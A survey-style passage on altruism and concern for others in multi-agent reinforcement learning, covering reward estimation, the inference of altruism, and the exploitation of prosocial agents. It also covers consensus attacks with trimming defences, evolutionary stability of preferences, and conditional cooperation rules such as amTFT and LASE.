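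In this example, the harm depends on the two groups having different routes available. On a network of parallel roads that all drivers can use, adding altruists never increases the total delay. On some more complicated networks, however, altruists can increase it even when everyone has the same routes. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for conditions that guarantee altruists will reduce congestion.

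Altruism can leave a game with no stable outcome. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik find that when some players are altruistic, there is often no equilibrium in which players don't randomise, though one always exists if the delay on each resource increases linearly with its number of users.

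## Estimating rewards that cannot be observed

So far, agents that cared about others have known the others' true rewards. A simulator can supply these rewards, but outside a simulator, an agent usually sees only what others do and what happens to them. For example, a driver can't tell directly how much another driver minds a delay. The agent can estimate the other's reward by calculating the reward it would have received in the same situation, or by inferring from the other's choices what it wants.

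### Applying one's own reward model to others

Mohamed and colleagues call judging others by one's own rewards self-reference. During training, each of their agents sees every agent's observations and actions, but only its own reward. From its own experience, agent i fits a model fᵢ that predicts the reward from an observation o, an action a and the next observation o′, by minimising the average of

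½ [fᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ′) − rᵢ]²

It then applies the same model to what happens to agent j:

r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

An agent that has learned that eating an apple brings a reward of 1 estimates the same reward for any agent it sees eating one. Agent i's estimate of agent j's reward is accurate if the same events reward both agents equally, j's observations show those events, and i has experienced similar ones. An agent that only cleans the river will soon have no recent examples of apple rewards, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training on them.

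The estimates replace the true rewards in the fading totals that Hughes and colleagues used to compare agents. Those totals make an agent that is cleaning look poor, even if apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore test an optional look-ahead:

xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + wγVᵢ(oⱼ′)

Here eᵢⱼ is the fading total of the estimates, Vᵢ is agent i's critic (its learned prediction of future return from an observation), and w puts the two terms on the same scale. Agent i thus estimates j's future return as the return i would expect in j's position.

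The estimates can enter learning through the reward or through the policy update. Self-Referenced Reward (SRR) adds a social term, such as a penalty for inequity, to the agent's reward. Self-Referenced Advantage (SRA) leaves the reward alone and changes how strongly each action is reinforced. PPO normally uses the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. In SRA, agent i calculates such a score for itself, qᵢᵢ, and one for every other agent, qᵢⱼ, using its own reward model and critic throughout. If it simply wants others to do well, it reinforces its action by

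qᵢᵢ + c × (average of qᵢⱼ over the other agents)

where c is the weight on the others. An action that is followed by unexpectedly good results for others becomes more likely, even if it brings the agent itself nothing.

### Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest

In Escape Room, five agents repeatedly choose whether to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. Pulling the lever gives a reward of −1. If at least three agents pull it at once, the door opens and each agent standing there receives 10, so the best possible total is 17. Ordinary PPO agents earned about 0. Agents using SRR with inequity aversion and the look-ahead reached 17, as did agents with true rewards, and benevolent SRA agents averaged 15.7. At every group size tested, from two agents to twelve, at least one self-referenced method reached the optimum, but with five or more agents only two or three of the sixteen variants came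 within 10% of it.

The same agents bore the burden of pulling the lever in every episode. With a record of who had earned more in the past, the agents shared this burden more evenly, but their total reward fell by about a quarter because they had no way to agree on who should pull next.

The table gives average results for five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. "Benevolence" means adding the others' average outcome to the objective. Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each return before taking the geometric mean and subtract it afterwards, so their Nash welfare can stay above zero when one agent gets nothing.

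| Game and method | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, own reward only | 248 | 5.4 | 37 |
| Cleanup, benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Cleanup, benevolence, SRA | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Cleanup, inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Cleanup, inequity aversion, SRR with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |
| Harvest, own reward only | 211 | 28 | 30 |
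| Harvest, benevolence, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Harvest, benevolence, SRA | 416 | 8.5 | 36 |

Benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most in Cleanup, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Benevolence doesn't prevent this, because an apple adds the same amount to the total whoever eats it.

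Access to true rewards did not by itself cause the split. Benevolent agents that used self-referenced estimates in the reward also left the poorest agent with nothing, while producing 1,512. Under SRA, the two poorest agents got more apples but still did 89% of the cleaning. Only SRR with inequity aversion and the look-ahead came close to dividing the cleaning equally. The two poorest agents did 51% of it, and an equal share would have been 40%.

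Look-ahead may explain the whole difference in this comparison. The agents with true rewards did not have it, and adding it to the self-referenced agents doubled their production in Cleanup. The comparison therefore does not show that estimated rewards are better than true ones for inequity-averse agents.

In Harvest, benevolent SRA agents learned restraint, eating their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for ordinary PPO agents. Agents with true rewards harvested more, but one of them took about 560 of the 657 apples. The Nash welfare figures for this game are weak evidence of concern for others, because a control group that only rescaled its own rewards had the highest score, 42. Harvest was also the hardest game for the reward model, which had to use image features that the policy had learned for other purposes. The penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what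 the reward model learned.

### When agents see only part of the map

In another test, each agent saw only the 15-by-15 window around itself. Benevolent SRA agents still produced about 1,280 in Cleanup, but the inequity-averse SRR agents, which had shared the work evenly, produced nothing.

The look-ahead caused the problem because it applied an agent's critic to another agent's window, which could show a part of the map that the critic had never learned to value. The reward estimates were not the cause, since their correlation with the true rewards was still 0.98 to 0.99. Without the look-ahead, these agents produced 111, while agents with true rewards produced 573. Agents with true rewards produced nothing when they used the look-ahead. Recognising that another agent has just eaten an apple is therefore much easier than judging how well it is likely to do next.

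### When some agents value apples more

In all these experiments, every agent received the same reward for an apple. Mohamed and colleagues then let two of the five Cleanup agents value an apple at 2 instead of 1. The poorest agent was still better off under the self-referenced methods than under the true-reward methods (101 against 1 with benevolence, and 224 against 117 with inequity aversion), while collective returns were similar. But no method, with or without true rewards, accounted for which agents valued apples more. The two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others, so their returns were about twice as high.

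For a benevolent agent, this error is mild. Counting another agent's apples at half their value has the same effect as halving the weight on that agent, and more apples still count as better. The error matters more for inequity aversion. Each self-referenced agent counts every apple at its own value, so it treats equal numbers of apples as equal rewards. To equalise the actual rewards, the high-value agents would have to eat half as many apples as the others.

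The agents with true rewards could detect this inequality but didn't act on it. Their settings came from the earlier experiments and included only a weak penalty for being ahead. Mohamed and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the test can't show whether self-reference would mislead an agent that would otherwise respond to the inequality.

It also leaves a larger question untested, because all the agents still wanted apples. Suppose the red forager can leave either a red berry or a blue one for the blue forager. By its own reward model, leaving the red berry is the more generous choice, although the blue forager would prefer the blue one. In the notation of Filos and colleagues, with features Φ and preference weights w, the projection error is

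Φ · (w_red − w_blue)

More experience makes the red forager's model of its own reward more accurate, but it does not reduce this error. If different events reward the two agents, as with predators and prey, an agent may have no relevant experience to project.

Projection can still work when agents rank outcomes in the same order. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, apply an agent's own Q-function with the roles swapped. The agent maximises

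Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + c Q(s, âⱼ, aᵢ)

where âⱼ is its prediction of how the other will respond to aᵢ. The second term is what the agent itself would expect if it took the other's action and the other took its own.

The test used a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. The first player got 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The second player's corresponding payoffs were 9, 7, −2 and −4. If the second player cooperates, the first player's cooperation raises the second player's payoff by 11, from −4 to 7. The first player estimates this benefit as 3, which with c = 0.5 is still enough to make cooperating better for the first player, by 4.5 to 4. Pairs using the method learned to cooperate, though a PPO partner easily exploits an agent that always follows this rule.

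### Inferring rewards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This requires a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp(βQ(s, a))

Higher values of β mean that the agent more reliably chooses the best action.

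Suppose the blue forager goes north on 88% of days and south on 12%. The logarithm of the odds is about 2, so β times the difference in value between the patches must be about 2. If β is 2, going north is worth about 1 more to the forager than going south, and if β is 1, it is worth about 2 more. We can tell from the forager's choices which patch it prefers, but we can't separate a strong preference from consistent choosing (a high β). *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers both rewards and rationality in competitive games, but only after fixing the overall size of the reward parameters.

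Even when β is known, several reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour. Suppose an agent receives a bonus on entering a room and loses the same amount, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. Its best choices stay the same, so an observer can't detect the bonus. When the data do not determine the rewards in a competitive Markov game, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs the whole set of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour instead of choosing one.

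### Telling an altruist from someone who enjoys helping

Altruism adds a further ambiguity. A cook who keeps passing tomatoes to a colleague may care about the colleague or may simply enjoy passing tomatoes. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two. They assume that agent i in a group of n maximises

rᵢ + [λᵢ/(n − 1)] Σₖ≠ᵢ rₖ

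Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, which can include enjoyment of helping, and λᵢ is its altruism. A selfish agent has λ = 0, and an agent with negative λ wants others to do badly. λ equals α/(1 − α), where α is the prosocial weight.

A simplified example shows why one group isn't enough. Let h be the cook's own enjoyment of passing a tomato, and g the colleague's gain from receiving it. The cook's preference for passing over not passing is

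d = h + λg

Suppose that d = 1 and g = 2. A cook with λ = 0.5 and no enjoyment of passing fits these numbers, and so does a selfish cook with h = 1. Now pair the same cook with a colleague who has no use for tomatoes, so that g = 0. The altruist's preference falls to 0, while the selfish cook's stays at 1. If it falls to 0.2 instead, then h = 0.2 and λ = 0.4. With two partners, B and C,

λ = (d_B − d_C)/(g_B − g_C)

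The observer also needs to know what each partner gains, and can learn this by watching them in other groups.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version for Markov games. They assume that β is known and that behaviour follows a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule given the others' policies. The n + 1 agents play in groups of n, and the observer must see each agent in at least two groups. For three cooks who work in pairs, seeing the three possible pairs is enough.

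The two groups must also differ enough in how the state changes after an agent's actions. For agent i, let T_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities when i takes action a and the others follow their policies. For each action, place the two groups' matrices I − γT_a side by side, where I is the identity matrix, then stack the resulting blocks for all actions. The stacked matrix must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. If this holds for every agent, the observer can determine each λ exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant.

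The proof supposes that the observer has the wrong value for one agent's altruism and asks whether another mistake could hide the error:

- Changing the agent's expected future returns can't hide it, because the rank condition allows only a constant change.
- Changing the agent's own rewards would require the same correction to work in both groups, although the altruism term differs between them.
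- Rescaling the other agents' rewards could cancel the error, but it would also change the predictions of how those agents behave.

The second step assumes that partners who behave differently also receive different rewards. This will usually be true, but they could receive the same rewards by coincidence. In the tomato example, g_B would then equal g_C, and λ would remain undetermined.

### How well the inference works

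In practice, the observer has limited recordings of behaviour and doesn't know β. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible rewards. Their preferred method first estimates the agents' policies from the recordings. It then gives a set of rewards R a probability proportional to

P(R) exp(−κΔ)

where P(R) is its probability before any observation. Δ measures how far the estimated policies are from Boltzmann responses to one another under R, and κ sets how strongly the method penalises that distance. The observed agents don't have to be in exact equilibrium.

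They tested the method on random games with three players, 512 states and a pool of four agents. With the same total amount of data, the error in estimated altruism was 0.024 with varied groups and 0.352 with a single group, on a scale where random guessing averages 1. The error in the agents' own estimated rewards was about one-seventh as large with varied groups as with a single group.

An alternative method, which calculates a full equilibrium for every candidate set of rewards, had an altruism error of only 0.059 with a single group. In theory, one group is not enough to determine the answer, so this method probably benefited from its prior assumptions, including limits on the size of the rewards. It was less reliable in four-player games and performed worse with more data.

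The researchers used a cooking game to test whether the estimates were good enough to act on. Three cooks, all selfish or slightly hostile, worked in pairs. One was rewarded for cooking, one for delivering soup and one for both. The researchers inferred the cooks' rewards and replaced one cook with an AI partner that used these estimates and a chosen level of altruism. When the estimates used data from all three pairs, the AI partner's effect on its colleague closely matched that of a partner that knew the true rewards.

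The researchers ran the same test with MAMQL, an earlier inference method that used data from a single pair. As they raised the AI partner's intended altruism, its colleague did no better and sometimes did worse, because the rewards the partner had inferred for the colleague differed from the actual ones. MAMQL was not designed to use data from several groups. The new method also became less accurate when it had data from only one pair, with its error in the colleague's return rising from 0.025 to 0.330.

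These results come from simulated agents whose behaviour followed the Boltzmann equilibrium the theory assumes. The agents also knew one another's rewards and were equally altruistic toward everyone. In additional tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that inference became difficult when behaviour was very random or almost deterministic.

### Projection errors and behavioural errors

Neither approach relies on agents' reports of their own rewards, which could be false. Self-reference also does not assume that agents are rational. If an agent accidentally moves into a fining beam, an observer with the same rewards correctly counts the loss, whereas an inference method that treats the move as deliberate may conclude that the agent hardly minds being fined. Inference has the advantage when tastes differ. The red forager can learn from the blue forager's choices that the blue forager prefers blue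 berries, but it cannot learn this from its own reward model.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, for example, gives all agents the same β. If one agent chose more consistently than the rest, the observer would tend to overestimate how much it had at stake, and so how much it gained from the others' help. The observer would then underestimate the others' altruism toward it.

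A cost missing from the model can hide a desire completely. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, study how people infer what a pair wants from what the pair does together. Their model includes the discomfort of intimate acts, such as biting from the same burrito:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here the constant γ determines how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. Suppose sharing a burrito has a risk of 4, takes no effort and is the only way for both people to eat. Coworkers with an intimacy of 0 would feel a discomfort of 4, so they will walk away even if they value the food at 3. An observer who ignores the relationship would conclude that they didn't want the food. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model that included discomfort captured people's judgments of desires and relationships.

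Mohamed and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches: an agent would start from its own reward model and correct it as it watches what others choose. They have not tested this. The method would resemble the earlier rule for combining one's own trials with another agent's, because the agent would rely most on projection when it has seen few of the other's choices. But that rule assumes that the new evidence becomes more accurate with more data. Seeing more choices would reduce the noise in the inferred rewards without correcting a wrong assumption about how the other agent chooses.

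## How agents that respond to others' rewards are exploited

An agent that accurately estimates another agent's reward can tell how to help it, but not whether it will get anything in return. Exploitation means that one agent gains and another loses because of how the second responds to rewards. This can happen without any plan to cheat. An independent learner looks for the behaviour that gives it the most reward, and with a helpful partner, that often means leaving the partner to do all the work.

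### Concern without conditions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a prosocial weight α above 0.2 cooperates even with an opponent that is certain to defect, and earns 0 while the opponent earns 5. Cooperating is optimal under the agent's own objective, so more training would not change its behaviour, though a designer who cares about its environmental reward might regret the choice of α.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) measured how much prosocial agents lose to selfish ones in Coins, a game where taking the other player's coin gives the collector 1 point and takes 2 from the other player. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards left each other's coins alone and earned 68 points each. When one of them played a selfishly trained agent, it ended with about −56 points and the selfish agent with about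 109. An agent that puts weight α on its partner's reward and 1 − α on its own values taking a partner's coin at (1 − α) − 2α. This is negative for any α above one third, so such an agent has no reason to take its partner's coins, however many of its own the partner takes.

Ordinary learners quickly learn to exploit such agents. When Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy to pure cooperation and trained the other on its own reward, the learner learned to take every coin. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) placed one agent that maximised the group's reward among three independent learners in Cleanup. The group-reward agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing. The agents with guilt that Hughes and colleagues trained had a similar weakness.

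### Overstated rewards

An agent's concern for others also gives them a reason to lie to it. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of everyone's rewards and has an hour to spend. Its own work would bring it 3, and helping a partner would bring the partner 2, so it should do its own work. If the partner claims that the help is worth 4 and the agent believes this, the agent helps. The partner gains 2 and the agent gives up 3, so the total is 2 instead of 3, although the agent believes it is 4.

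Lowering the prosocial weight α only means that the partner has to exaggerate more. The agent helps if α times the reported benefit exceeds (1 − α) × 3, so the partner must report more than 3 when α is 0.5 and more than 12 when α is 0.2. If the partner can report any number without penalty, it can do either just as easily. Capping reports helps. If nobody can report more than 10, an agent with α below 3/13 never gives up the hour, even for a partner who really would gain 10.

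Suppose there is also a second partner, for whom the help is truly worth 5. If both partners report honestly, the agent helps the second and the total is 5. But if the first falsely reports 10, the second must also report 10 or get no help. The agent then has to choose between them at random, which lowers the average total to 3.5, and it earns nothing itself.

An agent that infers rewards from choices is harder to fool, because its partner has to make choices that fit the false reward. A forager that wants to look desperate for blue berries must give up something it likes for them while the other agent is watching. The deception is worthwhile only if the help it attracts is worth more than what the forager gives up.

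### One agent that ignores the others

False information can spread further when agents build on one another's estimates. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents a way for agents with different private rewards to maximise their average return without revealing those rewards. All agents observe the state and everyone's actions. Each estimates how good the group's actions are for the average member, corrects this estimate with its own reward, and sends the result to its neighbours in a communication network. It then replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates, which it uses to improve its policy. Zhang and colleagues list robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of having no central controller.

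A small example shows why the averaging works. Three agents get rewards of 1, 2 and 6 from the same joint action. Each agent i holds an estimate λᵢ of the average reward, and at every step all three set

λᵢ ← average over j of [λⱼ + β(rⱼ − λⱼ)]

where β is the step size. All three estimates settle at 3, the true average. Suppose now that the third agent goes on learning from its own reward but ignores what the others send. Its estimate settles at 6, and the other two settle at

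(6 + 3β)/(1 + 2β)

This is 5.25 when β = 0.1 and 5.91 when β = 0.01. Methods of this kind shrink β over time so that the estimates converge. As β approaches zero, the others' estimates approach 6, because the correction from an agent's own reward shrinks with β but the influence of the third agent's messages does not.

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved the general result for a version of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm. If one agent skips the averaging step, every agent's estimates converge to those that fit that agent's reward alone. The others still follow the algorithm, but their policies now adjust to serve that agent's objective instead of the group's. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the others or send false numbers. It can also learn from a made-up reward, and the network will then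 pursue the goal that reward describes. The proof covers a single attacker and estimates that are linear in their parameters.

In a test with neural networks, five agents on a 6-by-6 grid each had to reach their own destination without colliding. Without an attacker, all five learned to do so. When one agent was an attacker, it learned to reach its destination, but the other four performed poorly. The attacker's reward depended on the others only through collisions, so it had little to gain from controlling them. The four performed poorly mainly because their estimates no longer contained any information about where they should go.

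### What trimming can guarantee

A common defence is to ignore extreme messages. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, first show that trimming each parameter separately is not enough, because an attacker can stay within the accepted range on every parameter and still distort the prediction they produce together. Their method reduces each neighbour's message to one number:

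εᵢⱼ = φᵀ(ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (β‖φ‖²)

Here φ lists the features of the current state, vᵢ are agent i's parameters, and ṽⱼ are the parameters i receives from neighbour j. The number estimates how far j's latest experience differed from j's prediction. Agent i discards up to H of the numbers above its own and up to H of those below, then updates its parameters with an average of the rest.

The guarantee requires that at most H agents in the network misbehave and that the network is (2H + 1)-robust. This means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that hears from 2H + 1 or more agents outside its group. Even if every agent hears every other, this takes at least 4H + 1 agents, so five are needed to withstand one attacker. If these conditions hold and the attackers' policies eventually stop changing, the cooperative agents' policies converge to the neighbourhood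 of a local maximum of their own average return. The method protects the agents only against bad messages, so an attacker can still block their way.

The size of this neighbourhood depends on how much the cooperative agents' rewards differ. If they all receive the same reward, it shrinks to a single point and false messages can't distort what they learn. If their rewards differ, trimming can cause the others to ignore an honest agent. Suppose an option gives four agents 1 each and a fifth agent 11, for an average of 3. With H = 1, each of the four discards the fifth agent's message as the highest. The fifth agent still listens to the four, so as β shrinks, all five come to believe that the average is 1. They would then prefer an option that gives everybody 2.

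In simulations with five agents, Figura and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker: one that ignored the others, one that sent constant values, and one that knew the whole problem and tried to minimise the others' rewards. Under all three attacks, the cooperative agents did badly without trimming (H = 0) and learned near-optimal policies with it (H = 1). When there was no attacker, trimming barely reduced performance, even though each agent had a different destination. Trimming may therefore do little harm to honest outliers when differences between rewards average out over many situations, but it should do more harm when the same agent is always the outlier.

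### Whether concern for others survives selection

If exploitation lowers altruists' environmental reward, they might disappear wherever the most successful agents multiply, either by reproducing or because designers copy them. Economists have studied this with models in which individuals act on their preferences and evolution selects among those preferences. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews three decades of this work.

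Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, compare the success of individuals with different preferences, assuming that they act rationally given their preferences and can observe their partners' preferences. Whether altruism or selfishness wins depends on whether more effort from one partner makes effort more worthwhile for the other (strategic complements) or less worthwhile (strategic substitutes).

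A simple game shows how this works. Two partners choose efforts x and y, and the first earns

x(12 + ½y − x)

with the roles reversed for the second. A selfish player's best reply to y is 6 + y/4, and that of a player with α = 1/4 is 6 + y/3. The table gives the earnings of each type when nearly everyone else in the population is of one type.

| Player | Partners observe preferences | Preferences are hidden |
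|---|---|---|
| Altruist among selfish players | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| Selfish player among selfish players | 64 | 64 |
| Altruist among altruists | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Selfish player among altruists | 66.9 | 68.1 |

When partners can observe preferences, an altruist does better than a selfish player in either population. A selfish partner knows that the altruist will work hard, so it works harder too, and this benefits the altruist. The partner gains even more, earning 66.9 to the altruist's 64.3. But selection still favors the altruist, because the selfish players in other pairs earn 64. If preferences are hidden, partners can't respond to the altruist's concern, and it works harder than is good for it.

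If ½ is replaced by k, the stable prosocial weight is k/2. When k is negative, efforts are substitutes, as when two firms sell in the same market, and the stable weight is also negative. A player known to be spiteful works harder than would otherwise be best for it, but this leads its partner to hold back, which benefits the spiteful player. In a reply, Bolle (2000) raised the questions of envy and malevolence.

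Being observed helps an altruist only if it gives the partner a reason to act differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't, because a selfish partner defects whatever it knows. The altruist therefore earns 0 from a selfish partner, while two selfish players earn 1 each.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed players to have any preferences over a game's outcomes, not just ones that put a weight on the other player's reward. If players observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. Otherwise, newcomers could behave like everyone else toward the existing population and reach a better outcome among themselves. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its original rewards, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For outcomes in which players don't randomise,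 these results largely hold when players almost always or almost never observe each other's preferences. The preferences that can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma are those of a player who prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.

The main objection is that a selfish player would profit from passing as an altruist. In the effort game, such a player would earn 68.1 among altruists, the same as if preferences were hidden. The argument for observed altruism therefore holds only if signals of concern for others are hard to fake. The models also assume that players quickly find an equilibrium for their preferences, which learning agents often fail to do.

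Hidden altruism can still survive if altruists meet one another more often than by chance. Suppose players in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet their own type with probability q and otherwise meet a random member of the population. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 3q, which is more than the defectors' 1 when q is above one third. A rare defector among cooperators earns 5 − 4q, which is less than the cooperators' 3 when q is above one half.

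### Cooperating only with cooperators

The best-known conditional rule for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A Markov game has no single cooperative move to copy, so Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), first trains two policies in self-play. One is cooperative and maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and the other is selfish.

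During the game, the agent follows the cooperative policy and keeps an account of what its partner gains by departing from it. After each of the partner's actions, it adds

d = Q(s, action taken) − Q(s, cooperative action)

where Q is the partner's expected return if both cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the difference by simulating the game many times from each action. When the account passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. Then it clears the account and cooperates again.

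In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 more than cooperating, and each round of mutual defection earns the partner 2 less than mutual cooperation. Two rounds of punishment are therefore enough to make defection unprofitable. A partner that keeps defecting gets 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The amTFT agent averages 0.67, less than the 1 it would get by always defecting, because it is exploited once after each return to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the last, which would make these losses rarer.

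The rule requires the agent to see its partner's actions and know their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, replaced this with a much simpler test. The agent cooperates as long as its own average reward stays above

T = (1 − c)ρ_CC + cρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average reward when only it cooperates, and c is a small allowance. They prove that, in the long run, the agent and a cooperative partner both earn the full cooperative reward, while a partner that keeps the agent's average reward below T earns no more than it would from mutual defection. A partner can still exploit the allowance by defecting occasionally. With c = 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is 2.7, and a partner that defects in just under a tenth of the rounds averages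 almost 3.2.

The table shows how the two rules did in Coins and in a version of Pong where a player who scores a point gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. The loss to a defector is how much less a strategy earns against a defector than another defector would. The last column shows what a partner gains by always cooperating with the strategy instead of always defecting.

| Game and strategy | Reward with its own kind | Loss to a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
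|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Coins, amTFT | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Pong, always cooperate | 0 | 18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pong, amTFT | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Pong, reward threshold | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Risky Pong, amTFT | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Risky Pong, reward threshold | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |

In ordinary Pong, both rules made cooperation the better choice for the partner, though a defector could still gain something at the expense of an agent following them. In Coins, a selfish learner trained against an amTFT agent learned to cooperate, and both agents earned more than two selfish agents would.

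### When conditional rules misfire

In the risky version of Pong, an agent that concedes a point loses 20 units of reward with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so the average loss is still 2. After conceding ten points, an agent still has a 35% chance of having lost nothing. Agents using the reward threshold therefore detected defectors too late in games of 1,000 steps, and defecting against them became profitable. amTFT was still protected because it judges an action by its expected effect. But two amTFT agents did worse together than two threshold agents, probably because errors in amTFT's simulations led it to punish cooperative partners.

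When outcomes are noisy, an agent using the threshold rule can also punish its partner for bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by choosing one of two dice, one of which usually produces an equal split. If the person chooses the fairer die but it gives an unequal split, an agent using the threshold rule treats them as a defector, while an agent judging intentions would consider which die they chose. Experiments suggest that people also respond strongly to the outcome.

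A stricter rule can fail even without noise. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested one that defects forever once its partner takes an action that its own cooperative policy would not have chosen. Two agents using this rule earned almost nothing in Coins, because separately trained cooperative policies differ slightly. amTFT ignores such differences if they don't change the partner's expected return.

An agent that responds to others' rewards can't easily ignore a difference in goals, because it has to assume a reward function for its partner. Suppose the red forager assumes that the blue forager shares its tastes, and its cooperative plan leaves each berry to whoever is nearer. If the blue forager takes a blue berry that is nearer to the red forager, the red forager calculates that its partner gained 1 by cheating. The berry is actually worth 2 to the blue forager and only 1 to the red forager, so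 the blue forager may be punished for raising their total reward.

An agent can use the threshold rule without knowing its partner's rewards, but the threshold assumes a certain level of help. In Cleanup, a partner might want only to explore the map and have no use for apples. It harms nobody, but the river gets dirtier than it would with a cooperative partner, and the agent's reward falls below the threshold. The agent then stops cleaning and gets fewer apples itself. This gives the explorer no reason to help, because punishment can change a partner's behaviour only if it takes away something the partner values.

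Both methods also assume that the players agree on what cooperation is. The methods define it as maximising the sum of rewards, and exclude games where this can be done in several incompatible ways. Agents with different reward functions may disagree even on the definition. If one forager aims for the plan with the largest total reward and the other for the plan that gives the worse-off forager the most, each can look like a defector to the other. The threshold rule also doesn't guarantee protection against a partner that will accept losses to do harm.

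### Gifts that depend on the partner's behaviour

Kong and colleagues' method, LASE, avoids punishment and adjusts generosity instead. Each agent gives a share of its reward to every other agent and keeps the rest. The share wᵢⱼ that agent i gives to agent j depends on how much better j's action was for i than i expected:

wᵢⱼ = [Qᵢ(**a**) − Σ π̂ⱼ(aⱼ′) Qᵢ(aⱼ′, **a**₋ⱼ)] / [(N − 1)(max Qᵢ − min Qᵢ)]

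Qᵢ(**a**) is agent i's expected return from the actions everyone actually took. The sum is over all the actions j could have taken, with the other agents' actions **a**₋ⱼ unchanged. Each action is weighted by π̂ⱼ, i's prediction of how likely j was to take it. The maximum and minimum are also over j's possible actions, and N is the number of agents. If the result is negative, the share is zero.

Suppose two players both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each had expected the other to do so with probability p. With the immediate rewards as Q, each gives away a share (3 − 3p)/3 = 1 − p of its reward. An agent that expected cooperation half the time gives away half of its reward of 3, and one that was certain of cooperation gives away nothing. The incentive to cooperate therefore weakens as players come to expect cooperation. If predictions were exact and players looked only one round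 ahead, they would settle at cooperating two thirds of the time.

Kong and colleagues used a milder dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 1 and defecting against a cooperator pays 1.2. The same calculation gives five sixths (about 83%) for this game, but their trained agents cooperated about 93% of the time. The figure may be higher partly because LASE predicts others' actions with a network that also learns to maximise the agent's own environmental reward. The network may therefore predict too little cooperation, so that even a reliable cooperator keeps exceeding its predictions.

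In Cleanup, a LASE agent gave more to a partner programmed to clean than to one programmed to collect apples. In a group of four LASE agents, one did all the cleaning and received the most gifts. With gifts counted, the equality score was 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents that maximised the group's total reward. Two of those agents earned nothing, but together the four collected more apples than the LASE group. When Kong and colleagues placed a single LASE agent among three independent learners, its gifts led one of them to clean. The group earned about as much as the group in which the lone altruist did all the cleaning, and the LASE agent, unlike the altruist, earned some reward itself.

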